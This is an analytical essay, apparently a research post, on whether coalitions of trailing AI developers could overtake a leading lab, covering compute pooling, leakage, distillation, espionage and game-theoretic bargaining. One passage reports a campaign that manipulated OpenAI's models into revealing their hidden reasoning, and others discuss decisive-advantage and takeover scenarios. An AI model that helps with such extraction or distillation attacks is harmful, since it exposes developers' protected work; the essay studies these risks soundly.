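These figures are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. The calculation makes the following assumptions:

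- Computing is the only input, and the December 2025 medians are correct.
- OpenAI, which has the most computing, also has the most capable AI.
- The coalition starts level with its best member, six months behind.
- The members pool their capacity immediately and at no cost.
- λ stays constant.
- Both sides expand their fleets at the same rate.
- AI speeds up research equally on both sides.
- The leader learns nothing from the coalition.

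The calculation also leaves out the one-time gain members would get from sharing discoveries they had kept private, as in Kokotajlo's toy model. That gain could be large if their discoveries differ.

Modest changes to these assumptions make a big difference. If integration stops the members' research for three months, the lead grows to nine months, and the coalition catches up about 18 months after it forms instead of ten.

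Suppose the leader's computing power grows fourfold each year and the coalition's threefold, the rates at which Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their spending. The members catch up in about 13 months if they pool everything, but never if they commit only half. With half, the leader matches their speed after about ten months, and by then they have closed only about half a month of the gap.

Help from AI could have the same effect. If the leader's unreleased AI makes its research 1.59 times as fast and the coalition gets no such help, even the full coalition stops gaining. By Greenblatt's exponent for labour, this speedup would require making the leader's researchers about 2.3 times as productive. But the coalition would have AI of its own, so the leader would need an advantage of that size over the coalition's AI. The coalition might also use the leader's products. *My picture of the present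 in AI* raises the possibility that most people at DeepMind already work with Anthropic's models.

### Whether computing is the right measure

The developer with the most computing power may not have the best AI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power. Yet *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, and that DeepMind's are substantially worse at coding and AI research. In May 2026, Epoch AI also ranked DeepMind behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents, although DeepMind was second in computing power. It described open models as not far behind in quality, including those from DeepSeek, which is not among the five developers with the most computing power.

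A coalition's prospects look much better if Anthropic is the leader. On the December 2025 figures, the other four projects together have 4.1 times its computing capacity. With λ = 0.5, they would move about twice as fast as Anthropic and close a six-month lead in just under six months. But if Anthropic can lead with so much less computing than its rivals, computing must explain less of the difference between projects than the formula assumes, which partly undermines the calculation.

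The share of computing used for research explains some of it. If OpenAI had used half its fleet for research and Anthropic two-thirds, their research computing would have been nearly equal, at about 870,000 and 790,000 H100-equivalents.

The methods matter too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to train a model of a given capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that such progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically assumed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),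 that count includes the later stages of training. Another commenter there pointed out that the strongest models may still have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models.

Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. OpenAI thus gained more from better reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, than from a better pretrained model.

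*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, using 2.5 times as much computing power for a training run has about the same effect as six months of progress in methods. A leader whose methods were six months ahead could therefore match the coalition's model with about 40% of the computing power.

The coalition's chips could still be valuable, because researchers need computing to find better methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research computing as its researchers became more productive. On that view, a coalition with more chips would eventually find better methods, but only after months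 of experiments.

### How many months separate the leaders

The six-month lead in the calculation is plausible for some pairs of developers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The gaps among the top American developers are harder to express in months, because the order depends on the task and companies keep some of their best models to themselves. The order can also change quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two* credits Anthropic with more than eight months of progress in two months of 2026, enough to gain six months on a rival moving at the usual pace. Todd is more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index of capabilities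 and may simply have caught up. Anthropic may also have trained an unusually large model, which would have brought forward gains that it could not repeat at the same rate.

If leads can appear or vanish this fast, ten months is a long time for a coalition to spend catching up. By then the leader might be a different company, perhaps one of the coalition's own members.

### Training one model across distant sites

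A coalition's computers would be scattered among many sites, but Kaplan's figure suggests that the members would not always need to use them all to train one model. An H100 running at a fifth of its rated peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A coalition could train such a model at a single site and use the others for experiments. Epoch AI notes that experiments already took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

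Distance would be a bigger obstacle for a run that needed all the members' chips. In ordinary training, the chips combine their changes to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on small language models while communicating 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. Both projects were tiny compared with frontier training runs, so they don't show how much efficiency a coalition would lose at that scale.

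One reason to attempt such a run anyway is that some improvements in method help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the most valuable techniques are like this, a coalition could benefit from methods that would help any member little on its own, and the square-root rule would understate the coalition's gain. But if frontier models continue to need only a small part of one company's chips, the members have less to gain from pooling their chips than from sharing what they know.

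## Leakage to the leader and the pull toward central control

If the members of a coalition gain more from sharing knowledge than from sharing chips, they have a security problem, because one person who understands a new training method can take it to a competitor, which nobody can do with a data centre. In his exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo used this difference to argue that the leader's ability to learn from the coalition would lead to a few people being in charge.

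Coalition members pool their results to move faster than the leader. If the leader can use those results too, it adds them to its own and stays ahead. So the members need a way to keep their discoveries from the leader.

A large group will find it hard to keep secrets from the leader. Kokotajlo thought that one company could, with effort, keep its secrets from the rest of the economy. He doubted that the rest of the economy could keep secrets from one powerful company, because some of its many people and organisations would leak or sell what they knew. His example was Britain, which passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and expertise abroad anyway. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he added that those spies had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company has much less to guard, and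 perhaps for only a few months or years.

Kokotajlo saw two ways to keep a coalition's discoveries from the leader. The coalition could impose an embargo, forbidding anyone who uses the discoveries to sell or show them to the leader. Or it could restrict the discoveries to a few people, such as the chief executives and boards of the member companies. Both methods concentrate power at the centre, because an embargo needs an authority that can police everyone who trades in the technology, and restricting knowledge needs an authority that decides who may know what.

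He also asked why a coalition strong enough to enforce a universal embargo would stop there. It could annex the leader or shut it down, and then it would not need to win a research race.

One answer is that an embargo is far less dangerous than a takeover. Companies can refuse to deal with a rival, but they can't lawfully seize it, and a state that tried to seize a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country would risk war. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China without trying to annex or close Chinese laboratories. But those restrictions are leaky. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Chinese developers respond by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using chips made at home. Kokotajlo's question therefore applies most strongly to a complete embargo, which would have to bind countries and companies that never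 joined the coalition.

A government can quickly impose an embargo on AI when it has authority over the developers. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version, and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. But this embargo protected the country that was already ahead, and the government had to command only two companies. Trailing projects in several countries would have no shared authority to impose an embargo unless they created one.

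### How much has to leak

A small extension of Kokotajlo's toy model illustrates how many secrets a coalition can lose and still stay ahead of the leader. Suppose 100 ideas are public and the leader has hoarded another 30. Nine trailing projects form a coalition, and each brings five ideas that nobody else has. The coalition can then use 145 ideas and the leader 130.

| Coalition ideas that reach the leader | Coalition can use | Leader can use |
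|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 130 |
| 15 (a third) | 145 | 145 |
| 45 (all) | 145 | 175 |

The coalition has lost its advantage by the time a third of its secrets have leaked.

Pooling would still have some value under total leakage, a point missing from Kokotajlo's argument. Before the nine projects combined, each could use 105 ideas, 25 fewer than the leader. Afterwards each can use 145, 30 fewer than the leader. If every project finds new ideas each year equal to a tenth of those it can already use, pooling cuts the time a trailing project needs to reach the leader's current position from about 2.4 years to about 2.1. This is useless to a coalition that wants to overtake the leader, but it helps somewhat if the coalition is a blocking one, which only needs to keep the leader's advantage small.

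The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each insider has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n insiders is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table sets p at 0.1%, an invented figure, so that each year one insider in a thousand leaks.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance of a leak within four months |
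|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 500 | 39% | 15% |
| 4,500 | 99% | 78% |

If one laboratory has 500 insiders, a coalition of nine such laboratories has 4,500. Each insider would have to be nine times less likely to leak for the coalition to be as safe as a single member.

The four-month column is there because a fast takeoff leaves less time for secrets to leak. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, since they depend partly on people who must win trust and rise through an organisation. But each leak would reveal more if a month of research produced as much as a year does now.

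The formula is crude because insiders differ in how much they know and their leaks are not independent. A spy may recruit colleagues, and a single flaw in a computer system can expose everything at once. Most leaks also reveal only part of a secret, and some never reach the leader.

### Publication, open models and staff

Results leak most easily through publication, because researchers want to publish. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that companies let their researchers publish partly to recruit good ones. He expected openness about science and source code to speed up AI development and make the race closer, which would leave the front-runner less room to slow down for safety. Published work also spreads quickly. For example, Prime Intellect was using a version of DiLoCo the year after DeepMind described it.

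Bostrom distinguished between openness about a developer's code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. A coalition could therefore tell everyone, including the leader, how it keeps its AI under control without revealing how it makes the AI more capable. These methods sometimes overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

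A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, gives away much more than one that publishes a paper. Anyone can run the model, alter it or train another model on its answers. Stanford FSI's *China's AI Heist* describes how such models are moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where they work without contacting a remote server. The developer then can't monitor users or cut them off. Some coalitions accept this from the start. The Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers organised by Nvidia, for example, releases its work openly. A central authority could stop publication and new open releases with a simple order, but it couldn't recall what had already been released.

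Leaks through people who change employers are harder to stop. A grand jury charged a Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. But a researcher can leak knowledge without stealing files, because much of what a researcher knows is which experiments failed. Members of a coalition could agree not to recruit from one another, but the leader would be free to hire from all of them. If Kokotajlo is right that progress depends on a few gifted people, the leader could learn a great deal by hiring two or three. A central authority can limit what each employee knows and pay people to stay, but those who leave will still remember what they learned.

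### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of prompts to a model and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS explains that the developer can also use the stronger model to clean training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts at a task. All of this can be done through ordinary use of the stronger model, without access to its weights, so measures that protect the weights don't prevent it.

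The best evidence comes from companies whose models others have copied. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

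CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its reasoning model, R1, on worked examples. If the three companies had divided Claude's output evenly, each would have had 8 to 21 times that amount.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Some details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between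 late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

Nobody has measured how much the copying helped. CNAS notes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be because those skills are the easiest to copy or because Chinese developers put most of their effort into them for profit. CNAS's stronger argument is that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for something that didn't work.

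Developers can limit what others learn by copying a model if they hide its reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tested how much this helps by training two copies of one model, the first on full reasoning and the second on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

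Outsiders can still extract a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign without offering hard evidence. OpenAI has since improved its defences. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

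That is a large improvement, but it protects only the reasoning. Copyists can still learn from the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that instead of questioning a model themselves, they can buy other people's conversations with it, which is harder to stop than direct copying.

Detection also gets harder when a developer sells through several outlets. A copyist can spread its requests over OpenAI's own service and the cloud platforms of Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company sees only some of them. CNAS adds that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, and that legal limits and privacy rules restrict developers' sharing of live warnings. A coalition whose members sold AI separately would have the same problem. To solve it, the coalition would need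 a common system for checking customers, which is a form of central control even if each member keeps its own laboratory.

Fear of distillation already encourages coordination at the national level. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to align Congress and the executive branch. It also points to plans for a centre where companies would share information about threats.

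These cases all involve followers copying a stronger model. A leader has less to learn from the answers of a coalition whose models are worse than its own, except in fields where the coalition is ahead. The risk of copying grows as the coalition's models improve, and once they become the best available, the former leader has a strong reason to copy them.

### Spying

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging the company's San Francisco offices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings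 with governments.

Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the engineer was free on a $1 million bond when prosecutors asked on 25 November to have him returned to custody.

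If the allegations are true, the case weakens the argument that central control will keep secrets safe. OpenAI had restricted its most sensitive discussions to a small group in one room, and the spy put the recorder in that room. Soviet agents inside the wartime atomic project also got past some of the strictest secrecy of their day. A central authority has fewer people to vet and fewer buildings to guard, but it also gives spies a single target more valuable than any member's laboratory was before.

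The table compares what an authority could do about each channel.

| Channel | What a central authority could do | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Forbid it, or review papers first | Products and announcements that reveal what is possible |
| Open-weight release | Stop new releases | Models already released |
| Staff moves | Limit what each person knows and pay people to stay | Whatever leavers remember |
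| Distillation | Check customers jointly and hide the model's reasoning | Answers that customers buy or resell |
| Spying | Guard fewer people and sites | Trusted insiders, who now have more to steal |

Control over staff does little against distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers that the coalition's AI gives to customers. To prevent this completely, the coalition would have to stop selling its best AI, or sell it only to customers it could trust not to pass on the answers.

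### Why the leader's own leaks matter

Christiano asked why the leader would be able to spy on everyone else when they could not spy on the leader. The reports of distillation support his doubt, because the companies that lost the most were among the world's most advanced.

In the toy model, leaks from the leader protect the coalition considerably. If half of the leader's 30 hoarded ideas escape, the coalition can use 160 ideas. It then stays ahead until two-thirds of its own secrets have reached the leader, instead of the one-third it could lose without those leaks. If both sides lose the same share of their secrets, the coalition stays ahead unless everything leaks, because it started with more secrets.

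Kokotajlo replied that the shares would not be equal, because a large and varied group has more people who might leak information. The formula for leaks supports this, provided the coalition's insiders all know the same things and are no more loyal than the leader's. The leader may also make better use of what it obtains. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that a slower team could learn to use stolen code skilfully within a few months. A team that is already ahead would probably learn faster.

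### Selling without teaching

Wei Dai suggested that a leader could rent out its AI without revealing its methods, and a coalition could do the same. Its members could earn money from outsiders, and even from the leader, while sharing their methods only among themselves. Christiano doubted that withdrawing from trade usually protects companies from spying enough to make up for the income they lose.

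Distillation weakens this reply but doesn't defeat it, because a buyer can't learn how to build the next model from purchased answers. A coalition that is still behind can sell fairly safely, because its answers are of little use to the leader. Once it is ahead, it would have to choose between income and secrecy in each market, and the members that depended most on sales would probably object to secrecy.

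### The price of secrecy

Secrecy also slows down the people who practise it. Laboratories can avoid repeating one another's experiments only if they know what the others have tried. Secrecy can also make recruitment harder, as Bostrom points out, because scientists who want to publish may prefer to work elsewhere.

Secrecy could easily slow research enough to cancel the benefit of the coalition. By the square-root rule, a coalition with 2.52 times the leader's computing power moves about 1.59 times as fast and closes a six-month gap in ten months. If secrecy slowed its research by a fifth more than it slowed the leader's, the coalition would need about 22 months. If the extra loss were a third, it would need almost nine years. The leader also has secrets to keep, but it has already built its organisation around them, while the coalition would need nine sets of researchers to work together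 without talking freely.

### Dividing the knowledge

The members could instead divide their secrets so that no person knows them all. Suppose the coalition splits its 45 ideas into nine sets of five, each known to a different group of 500 people. The chance of at least one leak in a year is still 99%, but one leak reveals five ideas instead of 45.

This helps, but less than it sounds. Each set has a 39% chance of leaking, so about 18 ideas reach the leader in an average year, and 15 are enough to erase the coalition's advantage. After a year, the coalition would still be ahead about 24% of the time, level 25% of the time and behind about half the time. If all 4,500 people knew everything and any leak revealed all of it, the coalition would be ahead only 1% of the time.

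The coalition does much better with a small inner group. It stays ahead as long as it protects more than 30 of its 45 ideas, even if all the others leak. If it entrusted 31 ideas to 50 people, that group would have a 5% chance of a leak each year. Everyone else could work openly with the remaining 14.

However, 50 people can't do the work of 4,500. Some discoveries are easy to confine. For example, members could send data and instructions to a common site and receive a finished model without seeing how the site trained it. Other discoveries are useful only if the people who run experiments every day understand them, and a coalition that confined those to 50 people would lose most of their value.

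### A secure core or a single project

Leakage therefore gives a coalition a strong reason to build a secure core, but the members don't have to merge everything. They can keep separate laboratories, sell their own products and publish their safety research, as long as a small group guards the discoveries that give them their edge over the leader. They would also need common rules on hiring, open releases and who may buy their best models.

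Kokotajlo was too quick to infer how many people hold power from how many know a secret. A board that represents every member could govern the core without understanding its methods, much as elected politicians controlled the Manhattan Project without being able to design a bomb. Whether members would get such a board, and whether it could control the people it supervised, are separate questions.

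Even so, a core would have considerable power over the members. Somebody has to decide who enters it, which member has broken the rules and whether to cut that member off. A laboratory that relies on methods it can't reproduce would find it hard to leave and carry on alone, and to that extent the coalition is already partly a single project.

The strength of the pull toward central control depends on the source of the coalition's advantage. If the advantage consists mainly of chips, data and large-scale engineering, the core can be small, because the leader can't copy those things from a leaked document. If it consists of a few powerful ideas that thousands of researchers must understand to use, a small core can't hold them. The members would then have to either accept that the leader will learn most of what they know, or bring their researchers under one management and watch them closely.

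## Free-riding, bargaining and defection among members

Even a coalition that kept its secrets perfectly would depend on how much its members chose to contribute. Each member answers to its own owners or government and knows that the others might beat the leader without its help. A laboratory can want the coalition to succeed and still send it weaker researchers and old chips.

The economist Mancur Olson explained free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group usually won't act together to further a common interest, because each member bears the whole burden of its own contribution and gets only a small share of the benefit. Social scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act together.

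Suppose nine trailing projects form a coalition. Each unit of effort a member contributes produces a benefit worth 3 units, which the nine share equally. The contributor gets back a third of a unit, so it loses two-thirds. If all nine contribute a unit, each receives 3 and comes out 2 ahead. If only eight contribute, the ninth comes out 2.67 ahead. Whatever the others do, a member is two-thirds of a unit better off contributing nothing. If all nine contribute nothing for this reason, they forgo a joint gain of 18 units.

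Real members would probably contribute something, but partial contributions can be almost as bad as none. Under the square-root rule, if the four trailing projects held back half their computing power, their catch-up time would increase from ten months to about four years.

### What makes members give more

In a coalition of n members, a member gets back 3/n of each unit it contributes. With three members, this return equals the contribution. With two, it is 1.5 units per unit contributed, so a pair of laboratories would contribute out of self-interest alone.

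One large member can have a similar effect. If one of the nine stands to receive 40% of the benefit, it gets back 1.2 units for every unit it contributes, so it will contribute even if nobody else does. The other eight can then benefit without contributing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, and he and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to the American share of NATO's costs.

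Olson's argument that larger groups have more trouble providing a shared benefit is strongest when members have to divide that benefit. Research results don't have to be divided, because one laboratory can use a training method without leaving less of it for the others. If a discovery is worth a third of a unit to every member however many there are, new members don't reduce the contributor's return. Later economists showed that total contributions can even rise as such a group grows, although each member gives less. But members do have to divide money from sales and control over the final system, so adding members should do more harm to a coalition seeking these than to one that only shares research.

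Experiments also suggest that group size matters less than Olson thought. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) tested groups of up to 100 people and found that large groups provided a shared benefit as well as small ones did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. That is encouraging for a coalition of nine, but people in such experiments usually play for small sums of their own. A chief executive who gave away a billion dollars' worth of computing would have to justify it to shareholders.

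Catching a leader may also be an all-or-nothing task. Suppose each of nine members receives a benefit of 3 if at least seven contribute, and nothing otherwise. If exactly six others contribute, a member gains 2 by becoming the seventh, after subtracting 1 for its own effort. If fewer do, its effort is wasted, and if more do, it receives the benefit without contributing. The two stable outcomes are that nobody contributes and that exactly seven do. Members mainly need assurance that enough others will join, although each would still prefer to be one of the two that stay out.

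A coalition can also reward contributors directly. In the original example, it could return 0.75 of each unit's yield to the giver and divide the other 2.25 equally among all nine members. The giver would then receive 0.75 plus 0.25, which equals the one unit it gave, and any larger direct return would make giving worthwhile. The reward might be time on the coalition's best model.

Such a scheme requires the coalition to measure what each member contributes. Inspectors can count chips and check how long they ran, but they can't easily tell whether a laboratory has kept its best idea to itself, because nobody else knows the idea exists. Members would therefore tend to share hardware more readily than discoveries, which is a problem for the coalition if the discoveries are worth more.

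The coalition could also expel members that don't contribute. If outsiders get nothing, a project that contributes one unit gains two by belonging, so it has no reason to hold back as long as the others would notice. But an expelled project keeps everything it has learned and may join the leader. Knowing this, the members might tolerate a good deal of shirking before expelling anyone.

### Dividing the prize

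Members that contribute fully still have to agree on who gets what. Suppose the leading project, A, has strength 4, B has strength 3 and C has strength 2, so any two together outweigh the third. Whichever pair combines wins a prize worth 100, and the third project gets nothing. B and C might begin by uniting against A and dividing the prize in proportion to their strength.

| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets |
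|---|---|---|---|
| B and C unite | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A makes C a better offer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B makes A a better offer | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| C makes B a better offer | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each new deal gives both of its parties more than they had under the previous one. After the last row, A can offer C 55 and keep 45, and the bidding starts again.

No division of the 100 is safe from counter-offers. Any two projects can get 100 by themselves, so a safe division would have to give every pair at least 100 between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each project twice, so the three projects would need at least 150 in all, but they have only 100. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on "the core", and in this game the core is empty.

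The leader can therefore always bid for a partner. Its greater strength gives it no other advantage here, because C is as useful to an ally as A is. A coalition may still form when the core is empty. Two projects may sign the first tolerable deal because they are tired of negotiating or short of time, but they will know that their deal could be outbid.

If partners customarily divided the prize in proportion to their strength, the trailing projects, B and C, would each do better with the other than with A. C would get 40 from a partnership with B but only 33 from one with A, and B would get 60 with C but only 43 with A. To separate them, A would have to promise one of them more than its customary share, and that project would have to believe the promise. Once A and C had beaten B, however, A would be twice as strong as C and could break its promise.

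Now suppose the leader has a strength of 4 and nine trailing projects have a strength of 1 each, for a total of 13. With three recruits, the leader has a combined strength of 7 and outweighs the other six projects. A coalition without the leader needs seven of the nine, because the leader could outweigh a coalition of six by recruiting the other three. Five trailing projects could beat the leader, but only if the other four stayed neutral.

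If seven trailing projects divide a prize of 100 equally, each gets about 14. The leader can offer three of them 20 each and still keep 40. It can choose three recruits from the nine trailing projects in 84 ways, whereas there are only 36 ways to form a coalition of seven without it. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of bargaining power, is the share of all possible joining orders in which a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The leader does so whenever it joins fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh out of ten, so it has 40% of the bargaining power with only 31% of the strength.

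### Surplus members

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that winning coalitions shed members they don't need. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, only coalitions just large enough to win will form when one side's gain is the other's loss, players can pay one another, and all are rational and perfectly informed. In similar real situations, people build coalitions only as large as they believe they need.

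In the example, nine united projects would get 11 each, but if seven of them dropped the other two, those seven would get 14 each. The two excluded projects might join the leader, but that would raise the leader's total only to 6, against the remaining coalition's 7.

Cutting a coalition to the minimum size it needs discourages free-riding but gives each member more bargaining power. If a coalition needs seven members to succeed and has exactly seven, none can free-ride safely, because the coalition fails without every member. For the same reason, any member can demand a larger share by threatening to leave. A coalition of nine could ignore two such threats, because it would still succeed if both members left.

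Riker's conditions don't fit AI projects very well. Nobody knows how much strength it would take to overtake a leader, so a prudent coalition would keep some spare members. A blocking coalition also has good reason to grow beyond the minimum it needs, because it has no prize to divide. If it succeeds, every member keeps its independence, and additional members take nothing away from the others.

### Proving what a member is worth

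Bargaining also goes wrong because each party knows things about itself that the others don't. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the costs of war. Part of his answer is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. A state that wants a better deal will claim to be strong whether it is or not, so its rivals learn nothing from the claim.

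His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have obtained a compromise by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

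A laboratory with a valuable secret method would have to show it to prospective partners to prove that it deserves a large share of the prize, but they could then use the method without paying. If the laboratory showed them nothing, they would assume it was exaggerating. When the members divided the work, the laboratory might instead understate what it had in order to contribute less.

### Who holds the joint system

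The other part of Fearon's answer is that even fully informed partners may fail to agree if they can't bind themselves. An agreement that suits both sides today may still collapse because one of them will later be able to break it and gain by doing so.

A coalition that builds one advanced AI system has to run it somewhere. Whoever controls the computers and staff when the system is finished may keep it, even if the treaty forbids this. The other members can foresee this when deciding how much to contribute.

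Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such fears are enough to cause a war. Two states divide a stream of benefits, and either can fight for all of it. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the value. One state would win with probability p today, but its chance will soon rise by Δ and stay there. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but it will never accept less than it could then get by fighting. If both care enough about the future, the declining state does better to fight now when

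Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is what fighting destroys. A large, rapid shift in power leads to war even if neither state is mistaken about anything.

The formula applies to a coalition of two equal laboratories if "fighting" means a break-up in which each tries to win alone. Suppose a break-up wastes a fifth of the prize. If the guest laboratory leaves now, it has an even chance of winning the rest, which is worth 0.4 of the prize. If it stays until the host is certain to win any struggle, the host can secure 0.8 alone, so the guest can expect at most 0.2. The guest should therefore leave now, and should stay only if a break-up would waste more than a third of the prize.

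A laboratory that joins a project hosted by another might stay in the coalition but withhold its best researchers and keep its own chips in reserve, so that it could still compete if the host betrayed it. This looks just like free-riding, but it needs a different remedy, because payments for each contribution won't reassure a laboratory that expects to lose everything at the end.

Each contribution of chips or trade secrets also makes the problem worse, because it strengthens the host in later bargaining. Powell discusses similar bargains over things that affect later bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that concedes high ground will face a stronger opponent the next time they bargain.

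An AI system can't be divided between partners, but Powell shows that indivisibility alone doesn't explain conflict. Suppose two equal partners would each expect to get 40 out of 100 from a struggle that wasted a fifth of the prize. If they tossed a coin for the system instead, each would expect 50, so both would prefer the toss beforehand. But the loser would get nothing by accepting the result and could expect 40 by fighting over it, so it would fight. The toss can't prevent a struggle because the partners have no way to hold each other to the result.

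Concessions may not protect a weaker party. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply Fearon's argument about commitment problems to a leading and a lagging AI, and conclude that the laggard has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. They allow that a leader might keep its word if it had much to gain from trade. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about states, and gives commitment problems as the main reason to expect a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

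These arguments also apply to the leader's offers to potential partners. A trailing project that deserts its allies for a share of the leader's victory can rely only on the leader's promise. The leader would have to pay in advance, with money or chips the recruit could keep, which would limit how much it could offer.

### Why future dealings offer less protection than usual

Companies and states often keep promises that nobody can enforce, because they expect to deal with each other again. In the nine-member example, a member that cooperates gains 2 in each round. If it cheats, it gains 2.67 once and then nothing, because the others stop contributing. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 2.67 when δ is above a quarter. So ordinary free-riding is fairly easy to control among partners who can see each other's actions and expect to keep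 working together.

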